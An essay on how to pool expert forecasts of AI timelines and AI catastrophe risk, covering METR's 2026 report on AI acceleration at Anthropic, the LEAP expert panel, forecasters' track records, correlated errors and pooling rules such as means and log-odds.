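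The AI Futures Project knew about the problem. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the method had "huge weaknesses", partly because nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to replace engineers. They added two other ways to set the date, one based on estimates of how much AI speeds up engineers' work and the other on AI companies' revenue. This is a sensible way to make a forecast less dependent on one method, and it does more than adding another forecaster who uses the same trend line.

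### One report moves many forecasts

In November 2026, many forecasts changed at once in response to one new document. METR had studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate wouldn't surprise it, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

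Most readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) can't check it. According to the assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk.

Within a week, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, reported that all of them now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. This is an AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it. In August even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The METR report was the largest single reason for the change. They supported the new date with several methods:

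| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent pace of progress in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | late 2027 |
| Their full model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

These four dates support one another less than they appear to, because the methods behind them take most of their information from METR's estimate or from Anthropic and its staff. If Anthropic's recent progress had some other cause, most of the dates would move later together.

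Other forecasters used the same report. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. She hadn't worked on the report or seen the redacted parts, and she thanked Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland for help and comments. The report is new evidence that people who trust METR should respond to, so none of this is herding. But someone who has already changed their forecast because of the report shouldn't change it again on hearing that Cotra and Kokotajlo did the same.

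Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks people moved too far. Tadepalli had first written an explainer that used Greenblatt's model of research progress and largely agreed with METR. Tadepalli now objects that Anthropic probably also gave its researchers much more computing power for experiments. If that power were twice its usual trend, Greenblatt's model would give progress 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI. Tadepalli also objects that the large speed-ups come from informal polls in which staff said how much faster AI made them, with an answer of 12 times in October. Researchers at OpenAI were instead asked how much staff or computing power they would give up to keep their best AI, and their answers imply a speed-up of about 1.3 times. With that figure, AI speeds up overall progress by only 10% to 12%, compared with the 70% that Lifland and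 colleagues derive from METR's estimate.

Tadepalli also points out that the report concerns the automation of AI research. It doesn't show that an AI that excels at AI research would soon excel at everything else, a step that people with long timelines usually dispute. Forecasters who rely on the report and assume this step have both the source and the assumption in common.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the updates went in the right direction but that many came late, since AI companies had been describing the same acceleration for months. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

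### What the largest panel expects

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys more than 330 computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people in the AI industry, along with members of the public and about 60 superforecasters. Its latest forecasts of general AI timelines come from its eighth survey, in April and May 2026, so they predate the METR report. The institute has published two later surveys, which cover risks and benefits.

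The eighth survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI on the market that beats nine in ten professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

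The date of 2050 is easy to misread, because it assumes that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying by the 80% gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and the chance doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. (This is approximate, since it multiplies the medians of two separate answers.)

Another result, from the first LEAP survey, caused more confusion. The survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked what share of the panel would later choose each description as the best match. The results were 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow, but as published they seemed to be the chances of each scenario. A forecaster who was certain that 30% of the panel would choose "slow" would give the same answer as one who thought 30% was only the most likely share. Similarly, a candidate whom forecasters expect to win 52% of the vote may have a 75% chance of winning the election.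 After readers pointed out the problem, the institute reworded the result as the share of panelists the average expert expects to choose each scenario.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts, and the rest to the uncertainty each expert expresses. A typical expert's range is therefore too narrow to represent the panel. If the two sources contribute equal variance, the combined distribution has a standard deviation 1.4 times that of a typical expert. Publishing only the median expert's date and range leaves out the disagreement.

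### How short forecasts about AI have fared

Most of the shorter-term forecasts that can now be checked predicted slower progress than occurred. The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022, included questions that have since resolved, and the institute scored 38 of them in a September 2025 report. Superforecasters and experts in the relevant fields did equally well, and much better than educated members of the public, but they underestimated AI progress and overestimated improvements in climate technology.

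| Forecast | Who made it and when | Median | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on a set of hard coding problems by the end of 2026 | LEAP experts, November–December 2025 | 14% | 33%, soon after the survey |
| Longest software task that AI does with 80% success by the end of 2026 | LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue rate by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
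| AI solves an open maths problem on the scale of a Millennium Prize Problem | AI researchers, December 2024 | about 2054 | September 2026 |

The first row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The experts had not expected a score of 33% until the end of 2030. The last two rows are among the cases Todd (2026) collected in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He also scored his own forecasts and found them too slow.

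LEAP also asked about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. In August and September 2025, the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to solve one, by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution, found by its AI, to the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids.

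The panel's 10% for 2027 was too high, although it first appears far too cautious. The question counted a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute said so, and the institute's rules require at least two years to pass after publication. A solution published in September 2026 can't qualify before September 2028, so the 2027 question will resolve "no". In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he had found this rule and gave 2% for 2027. He gave 40% for 2030, twice the panel's median.

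The panel therefore underestimated AI's mathematical ability, and at least half of the experts also overlooked the two-year rule or answered a looser question than the one asked. This second error was a shared one, because the rule was public and anyone who checked it could see that the solution would have to appear by the end of 2025. An average can also hide the fact that experts answered different questions. Mayland's 2% was a forecast about what a committee would do, whereas an expert who gave 10% may have been thinking about the mathematics.

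According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), experts who gave high probabilities often cited a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was within a year or a year and a half of solving one of the problems. Experts who gave low probabilities mostly didn't mention it, or dismissed it as a company promoting itself. One cited the president of the Clay Institute, who said five months later that AI was very far from saying anything serious about the problems. A few public remarks thus strongly influenced the forecasts, and the experts disagreed about whom to believe.

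### Mistakes, surprises and one trend

Todd describes both kinds of error in his own forecasts. In early 2025, AI had been improving faster for about a year. Todd put several forecasts halfway between the faster trend and the old one, and the faster trend continued. This error was close to a surprise, because nobody could tell at the time whether the faster trend would last. He also expected benchmark scores to rise by equal steps, but a rise from 2% to 4% typically takes about as long as a rise from 10% to 20%. This was a mistake, because the shape of these curves was known, and he says his forecasts improved once he corrected it.

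The best evidence that the panels made a mistake is that their errors continued. The tournament's forecasters underestimated AI on benchmarks in 2022. The institute had published that result by September 2025, yet two months later LEAP's experts expected 14% on coding problems where a new model soon scored 33%. In the spring of 2026, they expected the year's final time horizon to be about what METR measured before the survey had closed. A panel that keeps erring in the same direction after learning of the pattern could have adjusted its forecasts more. The slow response to inflation in 2021 and 2022 looked similar.

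Still, the table is weaker evidence than it appears. The same new models raised AI's scores on coding, mathematics and time horizons, so the four misses are closer to one miss than to four. Todd also wrote his review after a period of fast progress. If progress had stalled, the same forecasters would have overestimated it on every row, so their record doesn't prove that their forecasts of AGI in the 2040s will be too late.

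The forecasters were too slow about some things, but most of them expected AI to have little effect on economic growth and employment by now, and Todd notes that they have been right so far.

Expert forecasts of AI's usefulness were much too optimistic in at least one careful test. In early 2025 METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, with AI tools allowed or forbidden at random for each task. Economists METR consulted predicted that the tools would cut working time by 39%, machine-learning experts predicted 38%, and the programmers themselves predicted 24%. The tasks took 19% longer with the tools.

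The two expert groups' forecasts were within one percentage point of each other, and both were off by almost 60 points. Both groups had seen the same impressive benchmark results and heard the same enthusiastic accounts from users, and those accounts turned out to be unreliable. Even after finishing their tasks, the programmers believed that AI had saved them about 20% of their time. It's hard to call the forecasts a mistake, since no earlier trial of this kind on experienced programmers had given such a result, and 16 people is a small sample.

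METR repeated the experiment with newer tools later in 2025. Programmers who had also taken part in the first trial were about 18% faster with AI, though the interval ran from 38% faster to 9% slower. METR didn't trust the estimate, because many programmers had held back tasks they no longer wanted to do without AI, which probably made the tools look less useful than they were. The experts' prediction may therefore have been partly right but early. The errors in the first trial are still relevant to the November 2026 forecasts, because programmers had misjudged their own speed-up by about 39 percentage points, and forecasters who relied on staff polls at Anthropic were trusting the same kind of self-report.

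### How many forecasters is a panel of 300?

If the experts' errors about the date of AGI have a correlation of 0.3, a panel of 300 is as informative as 3.3 independent forecasters. If the correlation is 0.8, the figure for economists forecasting growth, the panel is as informative as 1.25. Nobody knows which correlation is closer to the truth for AI timelines. The experts share inputs, which suggests a high correlation, but they come from several fields, and some of them doubt that the METR trend matters at all.

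Errors that all the experts share move their dates together, so the spread of the dates doesn't show how large those errors are. Suppose the dates have a standard deviation of 15 years. The table shows the typical error of their average under different assumptions about what the experts share.

| Error correlation | Independent forecasters that 300 are worth | Typical error of the average date |
|---|---|---|
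| 0 | 300 | 0.9 years |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 30 years |

The same survey answers could have a typical error of less than a year or of three decades. These figures are only illustrative, because they assume that errors follow a symmetrical bell curve centred on zero, while real forecasts of AI dates have a long tail of late years. LEAP's experts gave 2050 and its superforecasters gave 2047, but this agreement is weak evidence for either date because both groups read the same news and saw the same background material in the survey.

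Earlier forecasts suggest that the forecasters' shared error has been large. In about five years, the typical Metaculus forecast of the time left until AGI fell from some 50 years to about five, which moved the expected date from around 2070 to around 2030. Whatever the true date is, at least one of those forecasts was wrong by 20 years or more, even though each pooled the views of a large crowd. The later forecasters had more evidence, so the change doesn't show that the earlier ones were careless.

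Forecasters also share the wording of the question. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the typical respondent expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but didn't expect them to be able to take over every occupation until 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close. Adding respondents wouldn't have shrunk the 69-year gap, which came from the wording.

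### The case for broad timelines

A large panel therefore doesn't justify a narrow range of dates. Toby Ord, who devised the card game with Ann, Bob and Carl, reached the same view in 2026 because experts disagree. He argues that everyone should hold broad timelines rather than short or long ones. His first reason is that smart, well-informed people from different fields have disagreed for years, so anyone with a narrow range has to assume they see more clearly than many of these people.

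Ord's second reason is that the experts are less certain than their reputations suggest. Before the METR report, Kokotajlo's forecast for AI as good as top experts at nearly all mental work peaked in 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord's own median for AI that transforms the world is 2038, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years away. He suggests that simply mixing the distributions that Cotra, Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, then at the research group Epoch AI, gave in 2023 would be a reasonable approach.

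Unlike averaging medians, mixing forecasters' distributions preserves their disagreement. If one forecaster is sure of 2028 and another of 2048, an equally weighted mixture gives each of those years a 50% chance, whereas averaging the dates gives 2038, a year that neither thinks likely.

One of several objections to the argument is about planning. If transformative AI arrives early, people will have less time to prepare, and fewer people are working on the problem now, so work that has an effect soon may be worth more than the probability of early arrival suggests. Ord partly agrees and recommends hedging against early arrival, but thinks that people already working on AI safety may be neglecting projects that take five years or more. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 20%, so a book that needs five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of its expected value.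 Someone can accept this objection about what to do and still think a broad range of dates is plausible.

A second objection is that the milestones are vague. Ord's threshold could mean AI able to take over the world or AI that makes half the population unemployable, and these might arrive years apart. Some of the breadth may then come from different readings of the question. That would be a reason to ask more exact questions, not to narrow the answer to a vague one.

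A third, more serious objection is that recent evidence should count for more than old disagreement. Todd judges that *AI 2027* has been among the most accurate forecasts, with events moving at 70% to 90% of the speed it predicted. Someone who weights forecasters by their record would therefore shift toward earlier dates. This seems partly right, but the record covers only about 18 months and mostly measures one trend, and Todd picked out the good forecasts afterwards. The record supports a shorter median much better than it supports a narrower range.

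The pooled forecast may also be too narrow. Ord's three forecasters know one another's work, and all extend trends in the same technology. If they share an error, the true date could fall outside all three ranges, and mixing the forecasts won't reveal the error.

### Pooling 1%, 5% and 50%

Forecasts of risk vary more than forecasts of dates, and the choice of pooling rule matters more. Suppose three experts give the chance of an AI catastrophe this century as 1%, 5% and 50%. The mean is 18.7% and the median is 5%. Averaging their log-odds of −4.60, −2.94 and 0 gives −2.51, or 7.5%. Doubling the average log-odds to −5.03 gives 0.65%.

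Each answer is right under a particular assumption about what the experts know.

The mean, 18.7%, is right if one of the three forecasters correctly understands how AI works and nobody can tell which one. There is then a one-in-three chance that the pessimist is correct and the risk is 50%. The other two forecasts together add only two percentage points to the mean.

The mean of log-odds, 7.5%, is reasonable if the three forecasters saw the same evidence and each misjudged its strength by a random amount, with errors in either direction equally likely on the log-odds scale. Their individual errors then cancel, and there is no further evidence to add.

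Doubling the log-odds gives 0.65%, but requires the strongest assumptions. It is correct if every expert started at 50% before seeing any evidence, and if about half the strength of each expert's evidence is shared and half is private. If all of it were private, tripling the log-odds would be correct and would give 0.05%. The average expert has moved from 50% down to 7.5%, so combining their separate reasons lowers the estimate further.

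But few people start at 50% on whether AI will cause a catastrophe, and the result depends heavily on where they did start:

| Starting point before any evidence | Pooled forecast after doubling the distance from it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.65% |
| 10% | 5.6% |
| 1% | 39% |

If everyone started at 1% because catastrophes are rare, the average expert has moved up to 7.5%, so their separate evidence points to danger. Pooling the same three forecasts then gives 39%, which is 60 times 0.65%. There is no agreed starting point for an event that has never happened, and one can't be derived from the forecasts.

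The log-odds rule is also sensitive to differences between very small probabilities. If the most optimistic expert lowers their estimate from 1% to one in a million, the mean falls only from 18.7% to 18.3%, but the mean of log-odds falls from 7.5% to 0.4%. People aren't good at telling such small numbers apart. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey of the public, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage. It was one in 15 million when they answered with odds of one in some number, after seeing examples of rare events such as lightning strikes.

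### Why two groups barely converged

Whether the experts' evidence is shared or private is partly an empirical question, because people who hold different evidence should move toward each other once they exchange it. The 2022 tournament tried this. It brought together 169 people, mostly superforecasters and specialists in the various risks. They forecast alone, then discussed the questions in teams, and the organisers rewarded them for persuasive arguments as well as for accuracy. The institute gave the results in *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023). These are the median forecasts at the end:

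| Chance by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts on the risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.1% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| Any cause kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 9% | 20% |
| Any cause leads to human extinction | 1% | 6% |

After months of discussion, the experts still put the chance of extinction from AI eight times as high as the superforecasters did. The Forecasting Research Institute then ran a smaller, more intensive version with 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The two groups worked together to find questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. Neither group moved much toward the other, and they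 expected one of the best questions they found to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one point.

The two sides appear to have weighed the same facts differently, since talking should have brought them closer if they had simply held different facts. The concerned specialists found arguments about what advanced AI might do convincing on their own, while the sceptics wanted to see a record of similar disasters first. The two groups were much closer about the next thousand years, over which the sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would severely harm humanity and the specialists gave 40%, so part of the dispute is about how soon things will change.

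This is moderate evidence against extremizing. People who have exchanged their reasons, like the superforecasters' teams, have little private evidence left, so the assumption behind the plain mean fits them better. The evidence would be stronger if everyone had engaged fully. Some of the tournament's participants may have skimmed the arguments or lost interest, and each side could then still hold evidence that the other had ignored.

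The two groups did equally well on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so their record doesn't show which to believe. All of those questions were about the near future, and skill at predicting a benchmark score might be weak evidence of skill at predicting extinction.

LEAP has newer numbers on risk. Its ninth survey, in May and June 2026, asked for the chance that AI directly causes the death of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers under two assumptions about progress up to 2030:

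| Catastrophe caused by AI by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

To get one overall figure, a pooler would need the chance of each kind of progress. The 23% and 28% from the first survey don't give these chances, because they are forecasts of how the panel will vote. Leaving out the moderate scenario, the risk by 2100 is 3.6% if rapid progress has a 20% chance and slow progress has the rest, and 6.8% if rapid progress has a 60% chance. One piece of news can also move a whole panel's estimates of risk by changing how likely they think rapid progress is. Everyone who became more confident of rapid progress after reading the METR report should also have raised their estimate of catastrophe, so a rise in the pooled risk would add no evidence beyond that report.

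### Why pool at all

Despite these flaws, it is hard to replace pooled AI forecasts with the best expert's forecast, because it is hard to know in advance who the best expert is. In 2022 the record gave no reason to prefer the specialists to the superforecasters, and the people who turned out to be right about the speed of progress were a minority whom most forecasters thought extreme. Someone who chooses a single forecaster today will usually choose one who already agrees with them.

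The plain mean is also still guaranteed to score at least as well as the experts do on average, whatever evidence or errors they share. With forecasts of 1%, 5% and 50%, the experts' average Brier score is 0.084 if no catastrophe happens and 0.711 if one does. The mean forecast scores 0.035 and 0.662 in those cases.

The mean is also useful for decisions. A government choosing how much to spend on prevention cares about the expected harm. If it thinks each of three experts might be right, that harm depends on the mean of their probabilities. A high forecast has a large effect on the mean, so one expert's 50% still counts heavily when another says 1%. A government that uses the mean therefore has to choose experts for their knowledge rather than for how alarmed they are.

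Two changes would make the pooled figures more informative. First, forecasters could publish the date or probability they would give if they ignored everyone else's opinion, alongside the one they give after considering others' views. Some forecasters on AI timelines already try to report the independent figure, to avoid cascades of deference. Second, each panel member could say how their forecast would change if a common input turned out to be wrong. If the median date moved by ten years when everyone assumed that METR's trend was misleading, readers would know that much of the panel's agreement came from one source.
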